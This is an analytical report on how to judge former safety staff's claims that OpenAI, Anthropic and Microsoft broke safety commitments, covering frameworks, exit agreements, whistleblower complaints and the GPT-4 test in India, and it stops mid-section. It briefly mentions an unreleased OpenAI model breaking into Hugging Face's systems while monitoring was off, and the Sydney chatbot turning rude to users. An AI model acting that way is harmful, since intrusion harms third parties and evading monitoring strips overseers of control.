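# Former AI safety staff's claims that developers broke their safety commitments: how good is the evidence?

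## What safety frameworks promise and how to grade a claim that a promise was broken

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both publish a safety framework, a policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and says what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Since 2024, a number of people who worked on safety at frontier developers, and one former member of OpenAI's board, have publicly said that the companies did not keep promises of this sort. Whether they are right depends both on what happened inside the companies and on what the companies had promised, because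 the promises often commit them to less than they seem to.

### Firm duties and hedged intentions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, covers three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area OpenAI defines a High and a Critical level of capability. Before a release, staff run a set of automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee judges whether the model has reached either level and whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendation. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

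OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It still applied the framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, to a model called Astra, the first it placed at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

Some of the promises are firm. OpenAI commits to running the automated tests on "every covered model" before deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. Other passages state an intention and leave room to drop it. OpenAI will bring in outside testers "when available and feasible", and only if it first decides that a model warrants deeper testing. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and describes them as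 "not hard commitments". Outsiders can tell from the dates whether Anthropic has missed a Risk Report. It would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken its promise about outside testers, because OpenAI decides both whether the testing is warranted and whether it is feasible.

Even the firm duties contain words that the company interprets. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model counts as "covered" when this is unclear, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on what its policy means. Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or to track and report noteworthy departures, so it can weaken them without breaking that promise if it reports the change. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's 2025 text "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance.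 That seems fair about the safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" risk by a standard OpenAI applies to itself, but less fair about the duty to test, because a dated test record could show that OpenAI had broken it.

### Pledges, procedures and laws

The framework is only one of four places an obligation can come from, and former staff often run them together under the word "commitments".

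Companies also make public pledges outside their frameworks, such as the voluntary commitments developers made to the White House and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Some pledges are much narrower. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it cited that promise when it published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). Other public statements fall short of a pledge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes full safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as "an aspirational north star". A former employee could therefore criticize OpenAI for training a model without a full safety case, but not for breaking a promise.

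Internal procedures bind staff, but outsiders may never see them. In fairness to the speaker, a claim about an internal rule can be accurate even if no public text supports it. For example, Anthropic gave its employees a revised policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. In between, an employee could have known of a broken rule that no one outside the company could look up.

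Legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on the companies' frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and protects some whistleblowers. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by covering their legal duties in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers its duties under the California law and the EU's code of practice, while its Preparedness Framework continues to include practices beyond what the law requires. A claim that "OpenAI broke its safety framework" could therefore refer to either document, only the first of which OpenAI wrote to show how it meets the law.

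OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its safety tests and their results. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article in a newsletter about AI companies, compared the omission with what OpenAI had committed to in Seoul. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a card. The claim that OpenAI broke its pledge therefore depends on what counts as a "frontier" model. A claim that it skipped the tests needs other evidence, because a company can run its tests without publishing anything.

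### Three kinds of allegation

Former staff mostly allege that a company skipped or rushed its testing, gave its safety work too few resources, or quietly changed what a policy meant. Each of these claims needs a different kind of proof.

It is easier to establish that a company broke its testing commitment by skipping tests than by rushing them. OpenAI committed to running the tests before deployment, but the sentence that makes this commitment sets no minimum number of days. A company that compresses a month of testing into a week may well test less effectively, but it may still have kept its commitment. To show that rushing broke the commitment, the person making the claim has to identify a test that nobody ran or that finished after the release.

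Claims of under-resourcing are harder to grade because companies seldom promise a specific amount. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, must see to the "allocation of sufficient resources", and reasonable people inside the company could disagree about what is sufficient. OpenAI did attach a number when it promised a share of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Without a number, a complaint about resources is usually a judgment about priorities. It may be a good judgment from someone well placed to make it, but no document can confirm it the way a budget can confirm that a company missed a promised figure.

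Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quiet reinterpretation when it replaced its framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". When the wording has changed, outsiders can check this kind of claim better than any other, by comparing the old and new texts. They also need to check how the company announced the change, since a company may weaken a policy openly. Anthropic did so in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI recounts. In version 3.0 Anthropic stopped promising to meet such a standard regardless of what its competitors did. It published its reasons, so the change was not quiet, though one can still object to it strongly.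 When the wording stays the same and only the company's interpretation changes (for example, a committee decides that a certain sort of model is no longer "covered"), outsiders may have nothing to compare, and the claim depends on the testimony of people who saw the decision.

### Four questions to ask of a claim

1. Which written commitment does the speaker cite?
2. What event does the speaker describe, and when did it happen?
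3. How does the speaker know?
4. What would show the claim false?

Grading a claim requires the date of the event because the promises keep changing. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first version required it to repeat its evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six. A four-month gap between evaluations would have broken the policy in the summer of 2024 but not a year later.

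The answer to the third question may be that the speaker ran the test, sat in the meeting where managers discussed it, or heard about it from a friend on another team. Speakers do not always say which, sometimes because a confidentiality agreement prevents them. The answer still matters more than the speaker's seniority. A junior engineer who ran an evaluation knows more about when it finished than a director who read a summary.

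The last question identifies claims that sound factual but depend on how a word is defined. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) noted in an update that nobody disputed the underlying arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. The two sides disagreed over whether to call this disbanding. A staff list could refute the claim that nobody worked in a unit called Preparedness on 1 August, but it could not refute the claim that the team had been disbanded until both sides agreed on what "disbanded" meant.

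### What an insider may fail to see

People who worked at a company may not know whether it kept its safety promises. A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete in 2025 that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even for staff, and that "I could never really tell what we had promised." This person also could not tell whether OpenAI had kept a given promise, or which colleagues were responsible for it. Obsolete did not give the person's name, team or dates of employment, so the remark is weakly supported, though it is plausible in a large company that restricts information. An employee who never saw a test take place may have been on the wrong team to see it, and a colleague who insists that everything was in order may know just as little.

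What staff can see also differs between companies and has changed over time. The framework OpenAI published on the day Obsolete's article appeared allowed employees to request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Anthropic now promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted versions with all staff who hold regular clearance. If a claim is about events after these policies began, readers can reasonably ask whether the person making it requested the summary or read the report.

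### A ladder of corroboration

Corroboration is support from a source that does not depend on the person who made the claim. Roughly in order of strength, a claim may have:

1. No corroboration. Everything rests on the speaker's word.
2. Colleagues who share the same source. If ten people heard a manager announce something at one meeting, they can confirm the announcement. They add almost nothing on whether the manager was right.
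3. An independent witness, who learned of the event by another route. An outside tester who knows what day the model arrived would be one.
4. A document from the time, such as a test log, an email or a dated report.
5. An admission by the company.

An admission ranks highest because companies rarely confess to things they did not do. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several ways it had fallen short. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic also said the lapses posed minimal risk, but that claim favours the company, so it deserves only the weight of any other statement from an interested party.

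The ladder also grades only the evidence that something happened. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not been running on the unreleased model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This acknowledgement puts the missing monitoring on the top rung. Showing that OpenAI broke a written promise would also require finding a text that called for monitoring on that model at that time.

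Testimony under oath does not have a rung of its own, because the oath adds more weight to what a witness saw than to what she only heard. A witness who lies under oath about something important risks prosecution for perjury, and opposing lawyers can usually cross-examine her, so her sworn account of what she saw deserves more trust than the same account in an interview. But suppose a researcher swears that her manager told her the company had skipped a test. Her oath covers what the manager said, but the manager took no oath and may have been guessing, so her testimony could be true even if the company ran the test. Lawyers call her statement hearsay when someone offers it to prove that the company skipped the test, though it may be very good evidence of what managers were telling staff.

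### One claim in two versions

Suppose a hypothetical developer has a duty like OpenAI's to run a full set of automated tests on every covered model before deployment. A former engineer might tell an interviewer, "They rushed the safety testing on the last model to beat a competitor." Or the engineer might say, "The company released the model to customers on 3 March. The framework in force that day required the full set of tests first. I ran the cyber tests, and they finished on 6 March."

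| Question | Vague version | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Which written commitment? | None | The duty to run all the tests before deployment |
| What event, and when? | "Rushed" testing, no date | Release on 3 March, cyber tests finished on 6 March |
| How does the speaker know? | No indication | Ran the tests |
| What would show it false? | Very little, since almost any pace can count as rushed | A log with an earlier finishing date, or proof that the model was not covered |

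The company can answer the precise version of the claim but not the vague one, and the precise version could be false even if the vague one is true. The company might produce a log showing that the tests ended on 1 March. It might argue that the model was a small update outside the framework, which would concede the dates but dispute that the framework required the tests. Or it might reply that another team had already run the same cyber tests in February, which an engineer in a siloed company might easily not know.

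Support for the engineer's claim would also vary in strength. Testimony from a friend who heard the story from the engineer would leave the claim on the same rung. Testimony from a contractor who was still waiting for the cyber results on 5 March would raise it to the third rung, and the log itself would raise it to the fourth. If the company later published a system card giving 6 March as the date, the timing would be beyond serious dispute. None of this would support the vague version's claim about the competitor. For that, the engineer would need evidence of why managers chose 3 March, such as a message from one of them giving the reason.

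## The exit agreements that restricted former OpenAI staff

Before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a contract that forbade them from ever criticizing the company, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Piper (2024) revealed the practice in Vox on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, and OpenAI withdrew most of it within a week. The contracts matter to almost every claim by former OpenAI staff because they help explain why many people stayed silent and why others spoke only in general terms.

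### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity that employees come to own, or "vest", over time. People in Silicon Valley normally treat vested equity as pay that nobody can take back. But exit documents that Vox obtained and published on 22 May required departing staff to sign a release within 60 days, giving up legal claims against the company, to keep their vested units. Staff often had less time than that. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and when one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

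*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main terms. Departing staff promised never to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also promised to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever", and Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Anyone who broke these promises would be liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit.

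It is unclear how much of this a court would have enforced. One former employee who signed commented under the post that they were later advised by lawyers that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the post read one of the clauses too broadly. But someone with most of their savings in OpenAI units might reasonably have preferred not to test the agreement in court.

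OpenAI could also put pressure on departing staff by limiting their ability to sell their equity. When one departing employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and warned instead that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their equity. Units that a person can never sell are worth little, so OpenAI could have made refusing to sign very costly while truthfully saying that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

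Piper wrote that the equity at stake for a departing employee was "likely worth millions of dollars", when investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion. More than 500 people might have signed, according to an estimate in the LessWrong post. The estimate is based on a list of former staff, not on signed contracts, and several people on the list replied that they had never signed, so the true number could be much lower.

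### Kokotajlo's refusal and what Altman knew

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left without signing the exit agreement. He wrote that he quit after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (AI that is generally smarter than people). Piper reported that he had publicly confirmed giving up what would probably have been a huge sum by refusing to sign, though she gave no figure.

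He may not have lost the money in the end. After Piper's article appeared, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. People close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologized and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

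The documents Vox published four days later made both accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, which included several clauses allowing OpenAI to take units back. Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman did know. His signature doesn't quite support that, since executives sometimes sign long legal papers without reading them. An email in which he discussed the clauses would be much better evidence. If he did not know, he approved terms that put his staff's pay at risk without learning what they were.

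Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in a declaration to a federal court in April 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and how far he was involved in them (Fortune, 2025). Markov was in a position to know what Altman told employees, but he was much less likely to know what Altman had understood when he signed. Because of this, and because Markov now worked for a competitor, Altman's signatures are stronger evidence of what he understood than the declaration is.

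The evidence that the threat existed is among the strongest in this subject. Former staff described it, the contracts contain it, and Altman admitted that the provision was there. This does not show that OpenAI broke a safety commitment, because its safety framework contained no promise about exit agreements.

### The release letters

OpenAI wrote to former staff on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, and that it promised not to cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company and the former employee had each promised not to criticize the other.

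Some letters released the recipient from the non-disparagement term, while in others OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. A former employee who later joined METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so it was unclear whether an email was legally binding. Another, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, noticed that the letter lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and didn't disclose the release until OpenAI's human resources staff gave permission.

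People disagreed about how many former staff were still under the terms. The LessWrong post counted only five who had publicly reported a release and suggested that many others had received no letter. Piper replied in the comments that everyone she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received one, except those with mutual agreements, who included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. People who signed before 2019 did not reliably get a letter, but those she knew of were released when they asked. In the weeks after the letters went out, Piper's account was probably the better guide, since she had spoken to many former employees and most people had little reason to announce a release. She could still have missed those who would not talk to a journalist.

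That summer Kwon repeated the promise in a letter to lawmakers, saying OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreements were mutual, NDTV reported. The lawmakers had also asked OpenAI to give up any other means of penalizing critics, such as stopping them from selling their equity. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's equity, which did not address that request. It had earlier told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked. It said it did not expect this to change, which is reassuring but is not a commitment.

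### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The seven who gave their names were Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and the two from Google DeepMind, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

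The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

1. To make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. To provide an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
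4. Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Until an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should be free to go straight to the public.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand when it sent the release letters. The fourth demand would have been more helpful to anyone trying to check a claim about skipped tests, because test results and internal emails are usually confidential.

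The letter's signatories wrote that companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept staff from voicing their concerns outside the company. The contracts Vox had published two weeks earlier lend some support to the claim about confidentiality, at least for OpenAI. The letter does not accuse any company of breaking a particular commitment.

The following month, Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote to Altman that the signatories of the open letter had announced that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The open letter contains no such statement. The words are close to those Kokotajlo had used about his own resignation, so Warren and Trahan in effect presented one man's reason for leaving as the joint view of a group. A reader counting how many people had made this criticism could easily have taken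 their letter for corroboration.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July, The Washington Post (2024) reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investment law. An SEC rule bars companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of that law to the agency. The complainants were anonymous, and it was unclear from their lawyers' letter whether there was more than one.

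KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm that represented them, lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret agreements that were themselves unlawful.
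- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, make OpenAI tell current and former staff about their rights, fine the company for each improper agreement, and have it correct its "culture of secrecy".

The second allegation matters most for the quality of the evidence. Former employees who cannot give details to a journalist can normally still give them to a regulator, but a duty to ask OpenAI first would have let the company control that route too. The complaint came from interested parties, but they attached the agreements, so the SEC could read the wording. OpenAI's reforms in May did not necessarily settle the matter. The lawyers cited KBR, an engineering company that the SEC penalized in 2015 even though it had agreed to correct its contracts and contact the staff who had signed them.

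Senator Chuck Grassley followed up on 1 August, asking Altman to say by 15 August how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced (Grassley, 2024). The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty or settlement over the contracts. This is only weak evidence that it found nothing wrong, because it often investigates in private and closes cases without comment.

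### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*) that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish added that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June 2024. According to McCandlish, people who had already signed were free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. Jack Clark, another cofounder, confirmed that this was the company's position.

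McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade it. A former employee confirmed signing one that explicitly forbade it. McCandlish then replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, which comes close to an admission. Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic, asked whether the company would still enforce the terms on subjects other than safety, and later reported that it had fully released him.

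This restraint was much weaker than OpenAI's. Companies usually offer severance pay to people they dismiss or lay off, and someone who refuses to sign gives up money they have not yet earned. OpenAI threatened to take away pay that people already owned. Both companies' agreements were secret, so outsiders could not tell which former employees were under such a term.

The promises OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024 do not cover people who leave Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. There is little public evidence about Google. One commenter on the LessWrong post reported having only a time-limited "nonsolicit clause" with Alphabet, Google's parent company, and never having had a non-disparagement agreement. One person's contract is not enough to assume the same of a colleague, let alone of someone leaving xAI or Meta. It is better to ask each speaker what they signed and whether they are allowed to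 say.

### What silence is worth

Suppose a company is neglecting safety and ten people who know it leave in the same year. If each has a 30% chance of saying so in public, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. An outsider who hears nothing has good reason to think that little is wrong. Now suppose a contract cuts each person's chance of speaking to 2%. The chance that all ten stay silent rises to about 82%, and the outsider can learn very little from their silence. In reality, people who leave influence one another, so these figures are not exact, but the contract would still make silence weaker evidence that little is wrong.

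The secrecy clause made the problem worse. Outsiders did not know about the contracts before May 2024, so they would have assumed that former staff were free to criticize OpenAI. The absence of complaints in those years is therefore poor evidence that the company was keeping its promises.

It is hard to say how strongly the contracts deterred people. The former employee at METR did not recall weighing the financial penalties and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Hilton thought that some signers might not have noticed the clause. Others clearly took it seriously, as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign shows. Given the contracts, former employees' silence is not evidence that OpenAI did nothing wrong, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing either, because most of those who said nothing may have had nothing to say.

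The LessWrong post suggested, as a partial remedy, that former staff who were free to criticize OpenAI say so publicly, so that the silence of the rest would stand out. This can work for non-disparagement terms, which bind only some former staff. It is much less useful for confidentiality, because nearly everyone who has worked at a frontier developer is bound by it.

### What confidentiality does to specificity

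The release letters left the duty of confidentiality in place. The former employee at METR ranked it as the biggest obstacle to criticism, ahead of the companies' informal power over people's careers and colleagues. The non-disclosure agreement already covered anything a person saw inside the company, so the non-disparagement term only affected criticism based on public facts. OpenAI's concession in May 2024 therefore allowed former staff to give their opinion of the company and argue from its published documents, but not to disclose what they had seen.

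Confidentiality affects some of the four questions for grading a claim more than others. A speaker can name a written commitment from a public document, but the event that allegedly broke it, its date, and the meeting or test log from which the speaker learned of it are often confidential. Someone who wants to speak without breaking a contract will therefore tend towards statements such as "safety was not a priority", which disclose nothing confidential and which nobody can check. The law does little to change this for public claims. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a lawyer's view that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to the press or private groups.

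Kokotajlo believed he was giving up a fortune in order to speak, which is good evidence that he was sincere. Whether OpenAI would really have taken the money doesn't matter here, because he expected to lose it, and few people would give up that much to spread a story they knew was false. His sacrifice therefore makes it very unlikely that he was lying about his reasons for leaving. But a sincere person can still be wrong about whether a test took place, particularly in a siloed company, so the sacrifice adds almost nothing on questions such as which day an evaluation finished.

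### Can vagueness also hide a weak claim?

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published on the day of the "Right to Warn" letter, complained that the signatories called the company reckless but offered few details. The signatories could point to the agreements that kept them from giving details, which the letter was largely about. But someone with a weak case could give the same explanation, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

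Confidentiality cannot explain why a speaker doesn't name the promise the company broke if that promise is in a published policy. It also doesn't usually prevent someone from saying in general terms how they know, for example that they worked on the tests themselves or heard about the problem from colleagues. A speaker who leaves out even this much probably either hasn't thought hard about which commitment was at stake or has a general grievance and no particular breach in mind.

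Readers can also judge a vague claim by what the former employee says once the restrictions loosen. A subpoena, a legislative hearing or a disclosure by the company may let them give dates and names. If they do, and the details match the records, the contract was probably why they were vague before. If they can speak safely and still offer only impressions, they may never have had much evidence for the claim.

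Some former staff have made fairly specific claims under much the same constraints. Kokotajlo, for example, alleged that GPT-4 had reached users in India before the joint OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Confidentiality makes such claims riskier, so it would be unfair to treat every vague statement as a bluff. But readers should not credit a vague claim with details the speaker might be withholding, because they cannot know whether those details exist.

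## GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board's review

Kokotajlo alleges that in 2022 Microsoft put GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model and not yet released, into a version of its Bing search engine and tested it on users in India without approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. His allegation is unusual because Microsoft first denied the central fact and later confirmed it.

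### What the board had to approve

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Staff prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through adversarial testing. The review also covered "capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do. Microsoft then ran its own review of the model as built into a product.

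Microsoft's description of the board gives neither the thresholds nor the names of its members. Outsiders therefore can't tell which executives could have confirmed or refuted Kokotajlo's account, or whether anyone responsible for Bing sat on the board.

According to the same paper, the companies set up the board's processes in 2021. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework only in December 2023, as Tong reported for Reuters, and Microsoft still described OpenAI's own policy as "in-progress" in its paper of 26 October 2023. The India test therefore can't have broken the Preparedness Framework. At most, it broke an internal procedure. Microsoft's description of that procedure dates from about a year after the test, so the rule in force in 2022 may have been worded differently.

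### Kokotajlo's account

Kevin Roose reported the allegation in The New York Times on 4 June 2024, the day the "Right to Warn" letter came out, in an article that the NZ Herald republished. It has four parts:

1. In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India.
2. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4.
3. Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. Kokotajlo said he "was told" this.
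4. The board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

Kokotajlo did not claim to have witnessed the missed approval. He had joined OpenAI in 2022, and his job was forecasting AI progress, not clearing models for release. Platformer called the allegation his "sole specific complaint" in the article and pointed out how hedged it was. It was reasonable to be sceptical given what was public that day.

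He also offered India as an example of his broader claim that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. One case, even if well proved, can't show how often they did. He would need to say how many models the board reviewed and how many it delayed.

Some evidence already supported the first part of the allegation and the claim of strange behaviour in the fourth. According to Futurism, testers in India were reporting problems with the chatbot on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum by late November 2022, more than two months before the Western launch. Fortune (2023) described an exchange from that month in which the chatbot, known as Sydney, "became rude" after a user compared it to a robot named Sofia. These users had no stake in a dispute that began 18 months later, so their posts are good evidence that Microsoft was testing a chatbot and that it misbehaved. The posts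 don't show which model the chatbot ran on or whether anyone had reviewed it.

### Microsoft's denial and its later confirmation

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told The New York Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

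This seemed to fit an earlier statement by a Microsoft spokesperson, who told Semafor in February 2023 that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". But GPT-4 did not exist in 2020, so the statement shows only that the tests started with earlier models. Microsoft could have changed the model at any point in the next two years.

The New Yorker returned to the story in April 2026 with an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary in an Indian newspaper, reports their finding that the deployment bypassed the joint board. It adds that Microsoft, which had first denied using GPT-4 in the India tests, confirmed it after the investigation was published. That timing rests on one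 sentence in a short news summary, and Microsoft may have corrected itself earlier.

The confirmation puts the second part of Kokotajlo's allegation on the top rung of the ladder of corroboration. It is weaker evidence for the third part, because Microsoft could admit that GPT-4 was in Bing without admitting that anyone had skipped a review. Still, the only approval Shaw mentioned was for the release in early 2023. An earlier approval would have been Microsoft's obvious defence once it had confirmed using GPT-4 in India before then, and it does not appear to have produced one. Together with the New Yorker's reporting, that makes it very likely that the tests went ahead without the review.

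Microsoft's 2023 paper dates the Deployment Safety Board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models that went through them, whereas Shaw credited the review of GPT-4 to a predecessor. Even if the board did not yet exist under that name in 2022, that would be a poor defence against the claim that it was bypassed, since by Microsoft's own account the two companies already had a joint process for reviewing models before release.

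Shaw's denial was wrong, but he may have made it in good faith. A spokesman usually repeats what product teams tell him, so the denial may well have been as second-hand as Kokotajlo's allegation. It sounded stronger because Shaw stated it flatly, while Kokotajlo's account included the qualifiers "some employees believed" and "was told". Many readers in June 2024 would have trusted Shaw's statement for that reason.

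In the same article, OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that employees could use an anonymous integrity hotline. Neither remark addressed India, although OpenAI had made GPT-4 and shared responsibility for the board, so it was well placed to find out whether Shaw was right.

### Rosie Campbell's testimony

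On 7 May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. She told the jury about the India deployment and said that the model itself had posed little risk but that the precedent mattered.

The precedent is worrying partly because the board's job may have included discovering what a model could do, in which case nobody could safely assume that GPT-4 was harmless before the board had reviewed it. Staff who skip one review without consequences may also find the next one easier to skip. But people often ignore a formality because they can see that little depends on it, and the same staff might have waited for the board if the model had frightened them. A single low-stakes case can't show which of these better describes Microsoft or OpenAI.

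Some of Campbell's testimony was awkward for the side that called her. She said under cross-examination that xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She had also signed the OpenAI staff letter asking for Altman's return after the directors dismissed him in November 2023. She signed because she thought that without him OpenAI might fall apart and end up inside Microsoft, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes Business Insider's report of the trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that when OpenAI's side asked about the enormous computing power AI development requires, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

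These answers make it hard to dismiss her as a partisan for Musk, but they don't show how she knew about the tests in India. In 2024 she was on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which thought about the risks of very advanced AI, and the reports of her career there don't connect her with the Bing tests two years earlier. If she learned of the missed review from colleagues, her testimony about it is hearsay.

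The same day, the jury heard former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley's allegation that Altman had misled people about whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. This allegation concerns a different model and launch, so it should not count as support for the claim about India.

### How the claim does on the four questions

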